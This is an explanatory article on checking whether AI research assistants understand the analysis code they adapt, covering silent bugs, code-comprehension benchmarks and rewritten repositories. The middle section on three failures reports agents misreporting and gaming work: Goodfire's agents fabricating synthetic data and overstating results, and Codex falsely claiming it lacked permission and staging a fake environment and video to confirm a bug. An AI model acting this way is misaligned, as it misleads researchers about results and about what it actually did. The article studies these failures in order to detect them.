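# Checking whether AI research assistants understand the analysis code they adapt

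## What it means to understand analysis code, and how an adaptation goes wrong unnoticed

Analysis code turns data, a model's outputs or a model's internal activity into a research result. Examples include a script that scores a chatbot's answers against a key and one that searches for where a neural network stores a fact. AI systems now write and modify much of this code. Code modified by an assistant can run without an error message and still compute something other than what the researcher wanted. This raises the question of how to tell whether the assistant understood the code's logic or reproduced a familiar pattern.

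The companies that build AI have begun to report how much of their own work it does. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) says that AI has partly automated some components of AI research, with humans still involved, but has not significantly accelerated the research from end to end. AI's share of Google's new code has risen more steeply. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code* reports that AI generated 25% of it in October 2024, 50% by the autumn of 2025 and 75% in 2026, with human developers reviewing it. Those percentages cover all the company's software, so they are only a rough guide to the scripts that researchers write for a single study.

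In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) described researchers who use coding agents throughout the day, often several at once, and who contribute code faster and run more experiments than before. People still judge which results to pursue. By November, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, the company's agents were finishing 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own, but they failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference, the running of trained models. More code and more experiments do not guarantee better findings. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked recent frontier models to discover a training technique as good as one from a human-written paper the models had never seen. The agents spent thousands of dollars of computing time on experiments, and their best attempts achieved 15% of the human method's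 gains.

It is harder to establish how much of this output scientists check. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. The scientists followed up about one request in three by asking for clarification, checking or revision. This probably underestimates checking, since a scientist can test an answer without writing back. The figure also isn't specific to code, since more than half of the average scientist's messages concerned reading and writing. Still, a good deal of code may go unchecked.

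### Why a clean run proves little

Analysis code usually forms a pipeline, a chain of steps from raw input to reported number. A typical pipeline loads a set of prompts, converts them into the form a model accepts, runs the model, records what happens inside it, and calculates a score. Each step uses the output of the previous one, so a mistake in loading can show up as a slightly odd final score, or not at all.

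Adapting code means changing part of it to reuse it for a new model, dataset or question. Researchers do this constantly. OpenAI's *Scientific computing in the age of agentic AI*, which describes how scientists now use agents to modernize research software, notes that many widely used tools began as code accompanying a paper, written by small academic teams. Such code tends to carry undocumented assumptions that held for the original study.

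When adapted code runs to the end, we know that every instruction could be carried out (the files existed and the tables had compatible shapes), but not that the instructions were right. Software developers catch some wrong instructions with tests, small programs that compare the code's output with an expected value. *You and Your Research Agent*, an account of several months' work with agents by Goodfire, an interpretability company (one that studies the internals of neural networks), explains why this method transfers badly to experiments. An agent fixing a bug in a product can rerun the tests until they pass, but an agent running an experiment has no comparable signal, because the correct output is what the experiment is meant to find out.

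Researchers can sometimes check an agent's adapted code against a known result. Goodfire gave its agent example code for loading Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, and a tool for picking out features inside it, then asked for features that matched known biology. The agent returned one that is active on stretches of DNA coding for ribosomal RNA, and researchers had already reported the same feature in the Evo 2 paper. That agreement is good evidence that the agent's code worked, at least for this feature. Most experiments can't be checked this way because researchers run them to find results that haven't been published.

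Tests also cover only what their author thought of. A test that checks whether the adapted script returns one row of numbers per prompt will pass even if the numbers are wrong. If the assistant wrote both the code and the test, any mistaken belief it had about the data is likely to affect both.

Habits from ordinary software make matters worse. Fred Hutch's *Writing scientific code using agents*, a guide from a research group at the Seattle cancer centre, contrasts a web server, which should keep running despite any bad input, with a data pipeline, which should stop when anything unexpected happens. Coding agents tend to add default values and suppress errors in both, because that counts as good code in most settings. In the guide's example, a script that cannot find the model it needs should stop with an error rather than quietly switch to the first model available. A pipeline with that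 fallback would print a reasonable-looking score for the wrong model. The guide attributes the tendency to training that rewards the average programmer's idea of good code, which is plausible but is one group's interpretation of its own experience.

A fault like this is a silent bug, which raises no error and gives a plausible but wrong result. The fallback is a silent bug that an assistant adds, but an adaptation can also produce one without adding anything wrong.

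### An illustrative case: the padding fault

The numbers in this example are made up. A researcher wants to know whether a language model represents some yes-or-no concept, such as whether a sentence describes something dangerous. The researcher trains a simple classifier, called a probe, on the model's activations (the values the network computes as it processes text) to test whether they carry that information. A program called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In a model that processes text from left to right, the activations at each token can draw only on that token and the ones before it. The last token of the prompt is therefore the natural place to look, because its activations are the only ones that can draw on the whole sentence.

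To save time, the script runs ten prompts through the model together. They must all be the same length, so the tokenizer fills out the shorter ones with a meaningless padding token. The original tokenizer puts the padding on the left, so every prompt ends in a real token. The script can then fetch the correct activation with the index -1, which in Python means the last item of a list.

An assistant now adapts the script to a new model whose tokenizer pads on the right. It changes the model's name, the layer number and the file paths but leaves the line with the -1 as it was, and the script runs. Four of the ten prompts are full length, so their last slot still holds the last real token, but the last slot of the other six holds padding.

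Suppose the probe is right 90% of the time at correct positions and 50% of the time on padding, which is what guessing achieves when half the answers are yes. The script then reports:

0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 50% = 36% + 30% = 66%

The researcher wrongly concludes that the model represents the concept weakly. Reading the same model at the right place would have given 90%.

More generally, if a share *f* of the prompts has full length, the reported accuracy is 50 + 40*f* per cent. With seven prompts in ten at full length the script would report 78%, and with one in ten, 54%. What looks like a measurement of the model is partly a measurement of how much the prompts vary in length. A researcher who tried the script on a single prompt would notice nothing, because a batch of one needs no padding and *f* is then 1. (Running the same prompts singly and in a batch, and comparing the two, would expose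 the fault.)

The 50% is a simplification, because in a left-to-right model the activations of a padding token on the right can still depend on the real words before it, and so may carry some trace of the concept. The reported score would then be above 66%, which if anything makes the fault harder to spot. Researchers would be suspicious of a score of 100%, and perhaps of exactly 50%, but a middling score looks like an ordinary disappointing result, which they would report in a sentence before moving on.

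The line `activations[:, -1]` fetches the last slot of each row, as it did before the change. The researcher wanted the last token of each prompt, which is in that slot under left padding, but under right padding the slot holds padding for shorter prompts. The adaptation therefore reduced the code's fidelity, the degree to which it carries out the method it is said to carry out. A reviewer who looked only at the lines the assistant changed would have found each of them correct.

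The example also shows what people usually mean by pattern-matching when they accuse an assistant of it. The assistant produces code or answers based on surface resemblance to familiar examples, without tracking what the code computes. Many adaptations only swap the model's name and the paths, and in many cases that is enough, which is partly why pattern-matching is hard to detect.

### Four abilities that can be tested

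"Understanding" is a vague term for research, so for analysis code it helps to replace it with four abilities that can each be tested by questions with right and wrong answers. An assistant that understands the probe script should be able to do the following.

- Predict what the code does. Given a prompt of five tokens in a block eight tokens wide, with padding on the right, which token does the index -1 fetch? (Padding. With padding on the left, it fetches the fifth token of the prompt.)
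- Find faults. Shown the adapted script and the new tokenizer's settings, the assistant should point to the indexing line, and should not raise five false alarms about lines that are fine.
- Make a correct change. A common repair counts the real tokens in each row and reads the position at which that count ends. For the five-token prompt this gives the fifth slot, which is right when the padding is on the right. On the old tokenizer the same repair would fetch the prompt's second token, since three slots of padding come first. So a change can mend the new case and break the old one.
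- Recognise when the code's assumptions fail. Some newer model might let every token draw on the whole sentence, including the words that come after it. The last token then has no special standing, and no repair to the index restores the original reasoning. The useful response is to tell the researcher that the method needs rethinking.

A person or a model can have one of these abilities without the others. A programmer may explain correctly what -1 does but not think to check which side the padding is on. Goodfire describes a case in which GPT-5, reading a record of another model's work, spotted an error in experiment code that Claude Sonnet 4 had written. Both models are from 2025, and one case is little evidence of how often this happens. But writing code and finding errors in it are evidently separate abilities, and a high score on one is weak evidence about the other. The last ability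 is probably the hardest to test, because the tester can't mention the problem. Asking "does this still work with right padding?" gives away most of the answer.

According to an old objection, no amount of behaviour can prove understanding. The philosopher John Searle gave the best-known version in 1980. He imagined a person in a closed room who knows no Chinese but produces fluent Chinese answers by following a rulebook for manipulating the characters. Similarly, an assistant might pass every test of the four abilities by means that nobody would call understanding, such as having seen near-identical questions in training.

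The objection may well be right as a claim about minds, but we don't need to settle it to judge how an assistant handles analysis code. A researcher needs the assistant to work reliably with a tokenizer, dataset or model that the original author never considered. A memorized answer helps only if the question has come up before, so a sensible way to check for memorization is to vary the conditions and see how performance changes. One way is to change the code's surface but keep the computation, for instance by renaming every variable. An assistant that tracks the logic should do as well as before. The other way is to keep the surface but change the computation, as the change of tokenizer does, in which case the assistant's answer should change.

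Even after this reply, the objection is partly right, because success on twenty variations does not guarantee success on the next one. Tests provide stronger or weaker evidence about how an assistant will perform under similar conditions. The term "pattern-matching" also needs caution, because it is a guess about how the assistant produced an answer. A drop in accuracy after a renaming supports that guess but does not show the process itself.

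### Three failures that look the same from outside

The 66% could end up in a finished write-up for at least three reasons, and only one of them is a failure of understanding.

The assistant may have misunderstood the code. It kept the -1 because nothing in its processing connected the new tokenizer with that line.

Or the assistant may know about the problem and take a shortcut. It writes in its working notes that short prompts now end in padding, tries a fix that crashes twice, and goes back to the version that runs.

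The assistant may instead have done the work and misreported it. It could have repaired the index, rerun the probe and obtained 90%, then copied the 66% from an earlier output file into the summary. This is plausible because Goodfire found that agents working with scripts tend to create new copies instead of editing the old ones. They leave behind files with names like `run_analysis_new.py` and `run_analysis_fixed_parallel.py`, making it easy to lose track of which version produced which number.

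Goodfire's list of what goes wrong matches these three fairly well. Under "shortcutting", Goodfire describes agents that could not obtain a dataset and generated synthetic data instead, in one case plotting the trend they expected to see. Under "p-hacking", a statistics term for trying analyses until one looks positive, Goodfire includes misleading reports of real results, such as calling an F1 score of 0.5 "meaningful signal" (F1 measures classification accuracy, and 1 is perfect) or featuring the one input in a hundred that worked. "Eureka"-ing is the closest to misunderstanding. The agent makes an error, gets an accuracy of 100%, and accepts it as a breakthrough. Goodfire reports all this from experience, without counts, and expected many of these habits to fade as models improved. All three faults make results look better than they are, whereas the padding fault makes them look worse,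 so an overseer watching for implausibly good results would miss it.

A single run can contain more than one of these failures. In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, Luu describes an ordinary software task in which Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, running GPT-5 or 5.1, was asked to find the change that had introduced a bug. Codex named a change from outside the possible dates, then one or two others that were plainly wrong, then a plausible one. Asked to prove or disprove its theory, it replied that it had written a test and confirmed the culprit. Luu asked for a video from the normal test environment. Codex said it lacked permission, which turned out to be false, and supplied a convincing video from a different setup that showed the feature working before the change and broken after it. Luu then tried to reproduce the bug by hand and found that Codex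 had built an artificial browser environment to stage the failure.

The early wrong answers look like misunderstanding, and the staged video is a shortcut combined with a false report. But the next change Codex named was the right one, so the earlier answers did not show that the system was incapable of solving the problem.

The three failures need different remedies. Better documentation or a more capable model may cure a misunderstanding, but neither does much about an assistant that noticed the problem and carried on. Closer monitoring of the work is more useful in that case. Rerunning the code and comparing its output with the write-up reveals a misreport, but it doesn't reveal the other two failures, because in both of them the code does print 66%.

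To tell a misunderstanding from a shortcut, a researcher can check the record of the run for signs that the assistant had noticed the problem. The researcher can also ask the assistant separately what the line fetches when the padding is on the right. A wrong answer points to misunderstanding. A right answer is ambiguous, because the assistant may know the fact when asked but not have used it while editing. That failure is also a gap in understanding, since it falls under the last of the four abilities. A comprehension test that asks the question directly will miss this gap. It will also miss shortcuts, because it has none of the obstacles that might prompt them, such as a dataset that won't download or a repair that keeps crashing.

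## Tests of code comprehension on small programs

Direct questions miss some gaps in an assistant's understanding, but the tester knows the right answers, which is an advantage over watching the assistant work. Researchers have therefore tested code comprehension mostly on small, self-contained programs whose behaviour they can determine by running them. The invented function below illustrates how the main tests work. It takes a model's quiz answers and the answer key, and returns the share of answers that match.

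```python
def score(answers, key):
    right = 0
    for i in range(len(key)):
        if answers[i] == key[i]:
            right = right + 1
    return right / len(key)
```

### Predicting what the code returns

The simplest test is to give a model a function and an input and ask for the output, without letting the model run any code. For example, the function `score` might return the fraction of answers that match a key. If the answers are a, b, c, d and the key is a, b, d, d, three of the four match, so the correct output is 0.75. Only an exact match is marked correct, so a reply of 0.5 gets no credit, even with a sensible explanation.

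CRUXEval, a benchmark from 2024, made this design popular. It has 800 Python functions of 3 to 13 lines, written by a language model. By the end of 2025 it was too easy for the best models. Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026), in *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, measured 99% accuracy for both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. When they gave each function ten new inputs, Gemini 3 Pro stayed at 99%, while GPT-5.2 fell to 80%. Gemini 3 Pro predicted every output correctly for 97% of the functions, and GPT-5.2 did so for 56%. Renaming the variables or rewriting the code without changing its behaviour lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy to 76% and Gemini 3 Pro's to between 96% and 98%.

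Memorisation of the benchmark may partly explain GPT-5.2's results, but other findings suggest that the set-up also matters a lot. When Spiess and colleagues added a few lines to the prompt about data types and errors, GPT-5.2 scored 76% on the original inputs, no better than on the new ones. In the 2026 revision of *Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?*, Orvalho and Kwiatkowska (2025) measured 86% for the same model on the original functions and 87% after renaming variables. So one model's score on one benchmark ranged from 76% to 99%, and the drop after renaming appeared in only one of the two studies. Spiess and colleagues also ran the commercial models at their default settings, as many developers do, so it is unclear how much GPT-5.2 reasoned before it answered.

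The amount of reasoning matters more than almost anything else. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (October 2026) reports a harder version of the test with 400 cases, most of them based on solutions to programming contests. Each program gets a short input and a long one (five and 1,002 characters in one case). For two further questions, the model has to give the values of several variables partway through a loop or just after it. For `score`, such a question might be what `right` holds after two passes through the loop (2 in the example above). The models answered with reasoning switched on or off and had no tools.

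| Model and setting | Short input | Long input | State inside loop | State after loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, reasoning on | 93.0% | 77.0% | 65.5% | 63.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, minimal reasoning | 46.2% | 32.9% | 7.8% | 12.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, reasoning on | 91.5% | 71.0% | 52.8% | 39.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, reasoning off | 19.2% | 14.5% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, reasoning on | 82.0% | 44.2% | 16.5% | 14.5% |
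| Qwen3.8-27B, reasoning off | 12.2% | 13.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With reasoning on, the best model still got about a third of the mid-run questions wrong. Across the four settings with reasoning on, switching a Python program from its short input to its long one turned 339 right answers wrong and only 26 wrong answers right. Longer inputs also bring larger numbers and different branches of the code, so we can't attribute the whole loss to length. The models did worst on a routine from NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks. GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning got 6 of 120 questions about it right, and every other setting got none right. One routine is a small sample, but research code relies heavily on libraries like this one.

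Asking an assistant to predict a program's output is useful even when it can run the code, because a mismatch between the expected and actual values is one of the few easy ways to tell that somebody has misread the code. Running `score` shows that it returns 0.75, but not whether the assistant expected 0.75. Still, predicting output is a narrower skill than programming. When Meta trained an eight-billion-parameter version of its Code World Model on records of running Python programs, its CRUXEval score rose from 44.6% to 73.9%, but its score on SWE-bench Verified, where models repair real software, went from 18.6% to 18.4%.

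Spiess and colleagues also tried inputs that make the function crash, as `score` does when the key is empty and the last line divides by zero. With CRUXEval's standard prompt, which doesn't mention errors, GPT-5.2 named the right error in 15% of the crashing cases and Gemini 3 Pro in 49%. When the team added an example and a sentence saying that the code might raise an error, the scores rose to 81% and 98%. Both models could evidently work out most of the errors but often didn't unless they were told an error was possible, and a researcher who doesn't know about a fault can't put a hint about it in the prompt.

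### Judging whether a property holds

Predicting one output requires following one run of the program. Judging whether a statement is true of every run is harder. For example, `score` always finishes, because its loop makes one pass per question, but it divides by zero when the key is empty. A single bad input is enough to refute a property, but the model has to find it. A model can be right about every property that holds simply by assuming the code is fine.

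Bayer, Zetzsche and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces*, built a test from 500 tasks on C programs of up to 400 lines, taken from an annual competition for verification software. In each task, a model judged whether a program had a given property, such as memory safety, the absence of numerical overflow, or termination. The property held in half the tasks, so a model that always answered yes would score 50%. Claude Opus 4.7 was right on 98.3% of the properties that held and 92.0% of the violations. All 14 models confirmed at least 84% of the properties that held, but four of them caught fewer than half of the violations.

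The difference matters to anyone who asks a model whether a script is sound. Suppose half of a set of programs are faulty. At Opus 4.7's rates, about 7.5% of the programs it approved would be faulty. For a model that catches 45% of violations and confirms 90% of sound programs, the figure would be about 38%, so its approval would be weak evidence that a program is sound. These rates also get worse as programs get longer. On programs of 101 to 200 lines, Opus 4.7 caught 77.7% of violations. Qwen3-32B, a smaller open model, caught 90.0% on programs of up to 25 lines but only 32.1% on those of 101 to 200.

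Even a very small program can cause trouble. In one task, the program takes a whole number `x` and repeatedly subtracts 2 until `x` is zero. If `x` starts at 6, it reaches zero and the program ends. If `x` starts at 3, it goes to 1, and the next subtraction should give −1. But the variable's type can't hold negative numbers, so the value wraps round to the largest number the type allows. That number is odd, so `x` runs down through the odd numbers again and the program never ends. Mistral Large 3, a model with 675 billion parameters, noticed the wrapping but still concluded that the sequence must eventually reach zero.

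Bayer and colleagues had a language model sort the 1,069 violations that the tested models had missed. In 44% of them, the answer did not account for the input that triggers the problem. In 27%, the answer described the bug but treated it as harmless. A researcher who reads the reasoning as well as the verdict can catch the bugs in this second group.

The models answered without writing out any reasoning first. Judging by the results for GPT-5.6 Sol, frontier models would probably do better with reasoning, but it doesn't help every model. For Qwen3-8B, reasoning alone changed violation detection from 49% to 48%. Its score with reasoning reached 67% only after Bayer and colleagues had also trained it on about 3,200 detailed records of how bugs arise in other C programs.

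### Following rules that contradict habit

A model might pass all of these tests because it has seen thousands of similar loops. To check whether it is reasoning about the code, a tester can change a rule of the programming language and state the new rule in the prompt. For example, if "+" now means subtraction, the variable `right` counts down to −3 and `score` returns −0.75. A model that answers 0.75 has used the usual meaning of "+".

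In *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave 11 then-frontier models programs written in a simplified version of C and a formal statement of what each construct does. Under the ordinary rules, the models predicted the final values of the variables with up to 90% accuracy. Accuracy fell by as much as 40 to 60 percentage points when the researchers altered the rules or made the programs more complex. When asked for the complete sequence of steps, the best models reached 35%.

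Those long answers leave room for slips that have little to do with understanding the rules. Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics*, therefore used a task with a shorter answer, PrEx, in which the model predicts whether a program runs or halts with an error, and if it halts, which rule it broke. They took 491 valid programs and made five broken versions of each, each with a different error. The errors were a `break` outside any loop, a stray `continue`, a division by zero, a remainder operation with zero, and an undeclared variable. They then ran all the programs under the ordinary rules, under swapped rules in which familiar symbols trade meanings, and under rules that replace the familiar symbols and keywords with invented ones.

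DeepSeek-Qwen 32B was tested on short programs adapted from human-written code. With one of the two ways of writing the rules, it scored 99% under the ordinary rules, 77% with swapped symbols and 98% with invented symbols. The 98% score suggests that this model can apply unfamiliar rules when the symbols have no usual meaning that conflicts with them.

The 77% is less impressive than it sounds, because a model that ignored the new rules would probably score roughly 83%, and no model scored above 81% with swapped symbols on these programs. The swap exchanges multiplication and division, so a division by zero appears on the page as a multiplication by zero, which looks harmless. The other four errors look the same as before. A model that ignored the rules would therefore miss one error type in five, but would probably pass most of the valid programs. It couldn't read an invented symbol without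 using the rules, which explains why the median loss across all the models was 32 points with invented symbols and only 19 with swapped ones, even though only the swapped symbols contradict habit.

Marinov and colleagues tested only open models of 3 to 32 billion parameters, and the frontier models in the earlier study date from 2025 or before. We don't know whether current frontier models still default to familiar meanings this often. This matters for research code because ordinary libraries also give one symbol several meanings. In NumPy, the usual Python library for numerical work, `A * B` multiplies two arrays entry by entry, but it performs matrix multiplication if both belong to an older matrix type. The index -1 in the probe script is a similar case.

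### Finding the same fault after a rewrite

Fault localisation means finding the line that makes a program go wrong. The tester takes a working program and a description of what it should do, then plants a fault, for instance by changing `range(len(key))` in `score` to `range(len(key) - 1)`. The loop now skips the last question, so the example returns 0.5 instead of 0.75. The tester asks the model for the faulty line. If the model finds it, the tester rewrites the program without changing what it does, perhaps by renaming `right` to `index`, adding a misleading comment, or inserting code that never runs. The fault is still there, so a model that found it by following the logic should find it again.

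Haroon, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Impact of Code Changes on the Fault Localizability*, did this on a large scale, generating 750,013 tasks from 1,307 Python and Java programs of at least 50 lines. They tested ten models from 2024 and 2025, ranging from small open ones such as Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the newest. In 78% of cases, the models failed to find a fault in the rewritten program that they had found in the original.

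The 78% failure rate covers only programs whose faults the model found in the original code, so it is not an overall error rate for rewritten code. If a model finds 40 of 100 planted faults, the testers rewrite only those 40 programs, and at a 78% failure rate the model finds about 9 of the faults again. We don't know how many of the 100 it would find if all the programs were rewritten, and it might well find some of the 60 it missed. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska found this pattern in output prediction. For 36.5% of the programs, SemCoder, a small coding model, failed on the original version but succeeded on at least one rewritten version. For GPT-5.2 the share was 2.7%.

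Retesting only the successes also exaggerates the drop in scores. A model that sometimes guesses the right line will tend to miss it on a second attempt, even if the program hasn't changed. We would need to know how often each model repeats its success on the unchanged program to isolate the effect of the rewriting. Luck may matter a good deal here, since the first-round scores were low. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found between 32% and 83% of the faults, depending on the language and the type of fault, and Qwen2.5-Coder found between 4% and 18%.

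The results also depended on the kind of rewrite. The models found the fault again in about 20% of cases after the researchers inserted code that never runs, 26% after they added misleading comments, and 29% after they used misleading variable names. These changes all add false or distracting information, which might also confuse a human reader. Reordering the functions in the Java programs adds no such information, yet accuracy on them fell by 83%, which is better evidence that the models relied on the layout of the code. The models also found more faults near the top of the file. Of the faults they located correctly, 56% were in the first quarter of the program and 6% were in the last, where analysis scripts often calculate the score.

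Results on small programs don't establish that rewriting code still makes the best new models fail. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska tested output prediction after unrolling loops, which means copying the last pass or two out of the loop and writing them separately. On contest programs, GPT-5.2 fell from 97% to 29% and Gemini 3 from 100% to 30%. But the weaker models also kept between a quarter and a third of their original scores. Such a uniform loss would arise if only about 30% of the programs contained a loop that the rewrite could handle and the rest counted as failures. This explanation is only inferred from the pattern, but it's a good reason not to rely on the figures. In tests by Spiess and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro lost less than four points when the code changed form. Researchers have begun to apply the same method to whole repositories.

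### When the explanation and the answer come apart

Asking an assistant to explain code can be a misleading test of whether it understands the code. Researchers have found good explanations alongside wrong answers, and poor explanations alongside correct ones.

A model can give a right answer with flawed reasoning. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska had experts read the reasoning behind every correct prediction on 479 contest programs. In the first version of the study, 61% of the correct answers from Llama 3.2, a model with three billion parameters, were based on flawed reasoning. In the 2026 revision, that share was 55%, compared with 0.2% for two much stronger models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3. Both may have been trained on these programs, since the benchmark dates from 2024, but flawed reasoning behind correct answers on small programs seems to be a weakness of small, older models.

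One example in the study shows how a model can give a correct answer with flawed reasoning, and how hard such reasoning is to label. A function checks whether a piece of text matches the initials of a list of words. Given the words "an" and "apple" and the text "a", it returns False because the initials spell "aa". IBM's Granite model first answered True. After being told that this was wrong, it switched to False, which was the only answer left, and explained incorrectly that the initials spell "an". Yet Orvalho and Kwiatkowska present this reply as an example of sound reasoning. Their experts may therefore have missed other flaws, and correct answers with flawed reasoning may be more common than the study reports, at least for the small models.

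In the opposite case, a model explains a concept correctly but then applies it wrongly. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, named this failure after the fake villages of Russian legend. In their opening example, GPT-4o correctly explains an ABAB rhyme scheme, writes lines that don't follow it, and then recognises that they don't.

The paper argues that an exam can reveal whether a person understands a subject, even though it samples only a tiny part of it, because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways and good questions rule those ways out. *H* is the set of all the ways in which people interpret a concept. A set of questions is a valid test, or "keystone", if the correct interpretation is the only member of *H* that leads to correct answers on all of them. If a model misunderstands the concept in a way that lies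 outside *H*, it may still pass the test.

To measure how often this happens, the researchers asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and then to use them. The definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. When a model had defined a concept correctly, it still failed 40% of the tasks that asked for a new example and 40% of those that asked it to edit an existing one. Deciding whether an example fitted the concept went wrong about 27% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. (The paper reports this as 0.55, on a scale where 1 means chance.)

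None of the concepts concerned code, and the models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old. Some of the failures may also have causes other than misunderstanding, since writing a rhyming poem requires control over sound as well as knowledge of the scheme. But the point about exams doesn't depend on these scores, and editing is the task closest to adapting a script. When an assistant explains padding clearly, it shows only that it can describe padding. Asking it to predict what a line of code will do with a specific prompt, then running the line to compare, is more informative. A wrong explanation is still a useful warning, but a correct one is weaker evidence of understanding from an assistant than it would be from a colleague.

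### What carries over to research code

Failure on these tests is better evidence of how a model will handle a research pipeline than success is. A model that loses track of one variable in a ten-line loop is unlikely to follow a pipeline with hundreds of variables. Success on ten lines leaves most of the pipeline untested, and length alone can cause errors, as it seems to have done in the C programs. Those programs were single files of at most 400 lines, while research pipelines often run across many files and call libraries whose code the model isn't shown. However, a research agent can run parts of the pipeline, while the models in these tests had to work everything out unaided. A researcher can also run a small test of this kind by taking one suspicious line from a pipeline and asking the model for its output on an input short enough to check by hand.

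The tests also include a statement of what the program should do, which research code usually lacks. Bayer and colleagues supplied the property, Marinov and colleagues the rules of the language, and Haroon and colleagues a description of the intended behaviour. Haroon and colleagues discarded every task in which none of their models could find the fault, because the description might have been too vague. In a research project, the description may be a paragraph in a paper or an idea that the researcher never wrote down. For example, the requirement that the probe script read the last real token of each prompt is not written anywhere.

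Such tests cannot detect some faults because they depend on scientific assumptions. If the model taking the quiz refuses one of the four questions and gets the other three right, the function `score` counts the refusal as a wrong answer and returns 0.75. That is correct if the researcher wants to know how often the model gives a useful answer. If the researcher wants to know how often the model is right when it does answer, the result should be 3 out of 3. An assistant could predict every output of `score`, prove that it always finishes, and find any planted fault, yet still use it for the wrong study. Testers can check for this kind of fault only by planting examples in real research papers and code, where the scientific question determines which score is correct.

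## Agents on repositories rewritten without changing what the code does

Most tests of coding agents use whole repositories, meaning all the files in a software project. The best known is SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. For each task, the agent gets an issue (a user's bug report or request) and the code from before a human developer resolved the issue. The agent passes if its edits make hidden tests for the fix succeed without breaking tests that succeeded before.

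These projects are popular, so their code, issues and fixes are probably in the training data of most large models. An agent may therefore be able to repair Django, a framework for building websites, partly because its model was trained on Django's code. It doesn't have this advantage with a researcher's own scripts. Researchers have tested how much agents depend on familiar code by rewriting the repositories to look different but behave the same, then giving agents the same tasks.

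### What models already know about these projects

*The SWE-Bench Illusion* (Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam, 2025) gave ten models from 2024 and 2025 the name of a project and the text of an issue, and asked which file needed changing. OpenAI's o3 named a correct file in 76% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks without seeing any code. On tasks from other popular projects outside the benchmark, the best models named a correct file in little more than half. The gap remained when issues that mentioned file paths were left out. Some of this is ordinary expertise, since an experienced Django developer could also guess where the code for checking usernames is. But an agent that can name the file without seeing the code can skip the search for the relevant code, which is a large part of the work in an unfamiliar pipeline.

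Models also remember some of the fixes. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about each task for up to 15 turns. Given only a task's ID, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the exact change to the pattern that Django usernames must match. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the code verbatim. OpenAI picked these as strong examples, so they don't show how common such recall is.

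Recall can also determine whether an agent passes. In one Django task, the hidden tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't explicitly specify. While reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1. OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

It is harder to say how much familiarity raises scores. *BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) removed the tasks whose fixes were probably in a model's training data. The top ten entries then lost more than 20% of their original scores on medium-difficulty tasks. The loss shrank from 40% in 2023 to 5% in 2025, which suggests that newer models depend less on having seen the answer. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a newer benchmark, provides further evidence, since patches by Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 overlapped little with the human-written ones. But removing tasks changes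 the set being scored, and the remaining tasks may be harder for other reasons. Rewriting a repository avoids this problem because the agent attempts the same task in both forms.

### How to rewrite a repository safely

In August, Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents*, used 14 small transformations that leave a program's behaviour the same. Applying three of them to the quiz-scoring function from the previous section might give this:

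```python
def score(answers, key):
    right = 0
    for i in range(len(key)):
        if False:
            spare = 0
        if not not (answers[i] == key[i]):
            right = 1 + right
    return right / len(key)
```

The block under `if False` never runs, the two negations cancel out, and the order of the addition makes no difference. The function still returns 0.75 for the earlier example. Two of the other transformations plant decoys by copying a method name or a phrase from the issue into code that does nothing, so an agent that searches for that text finds the decoy too.

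For each variant of a repository, a program picked three transformations at random and applied each to 70% of the places where it could be used. The program always covered the files that the human fix had changed, plus a random share of the other files. The transformations targeted a median of about 7% of the lines. The names of files, classes and functions stayed the same.

Even small edits can change what the code in a large project does. Swapping `a + b` for `b + a` is safe for numbers but not for text, and some programs inspect their own variables, so adding an unused one can change what they do. Mahmud and colleagues therefore applied each transformation everywhere it fitted in three projects and ran about 43,000 tests, all of which gave the same results as before. Before giving each variant to an agent, they also checked that the bug was still there and the rest of the code still worked.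 This is good evidence that behaviour was unchanged, although tests can miss differences.

In September, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, went further, with four kinds of change:

- rewording the issue
- renaming the project's own files, modules, classes and functions
- reordering the functions and classes within a file
- rewriting the code around the bug in a different form, with the bug left in.

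With renaming, the agent sees `QuerySet`, Django's class for database queries, as something like `LedgerSuite`. The real code keeps its old names, and a translation program shows the agent the new ones and converts its commands back before they run. For the reordered and rewritten code, Chen and colleagues ran the project's tests and kept a version only if the bug remained and everything else worked. Human reviewers also compared 100 original and altered tasks for each kind of change.

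### Small losses from local changes

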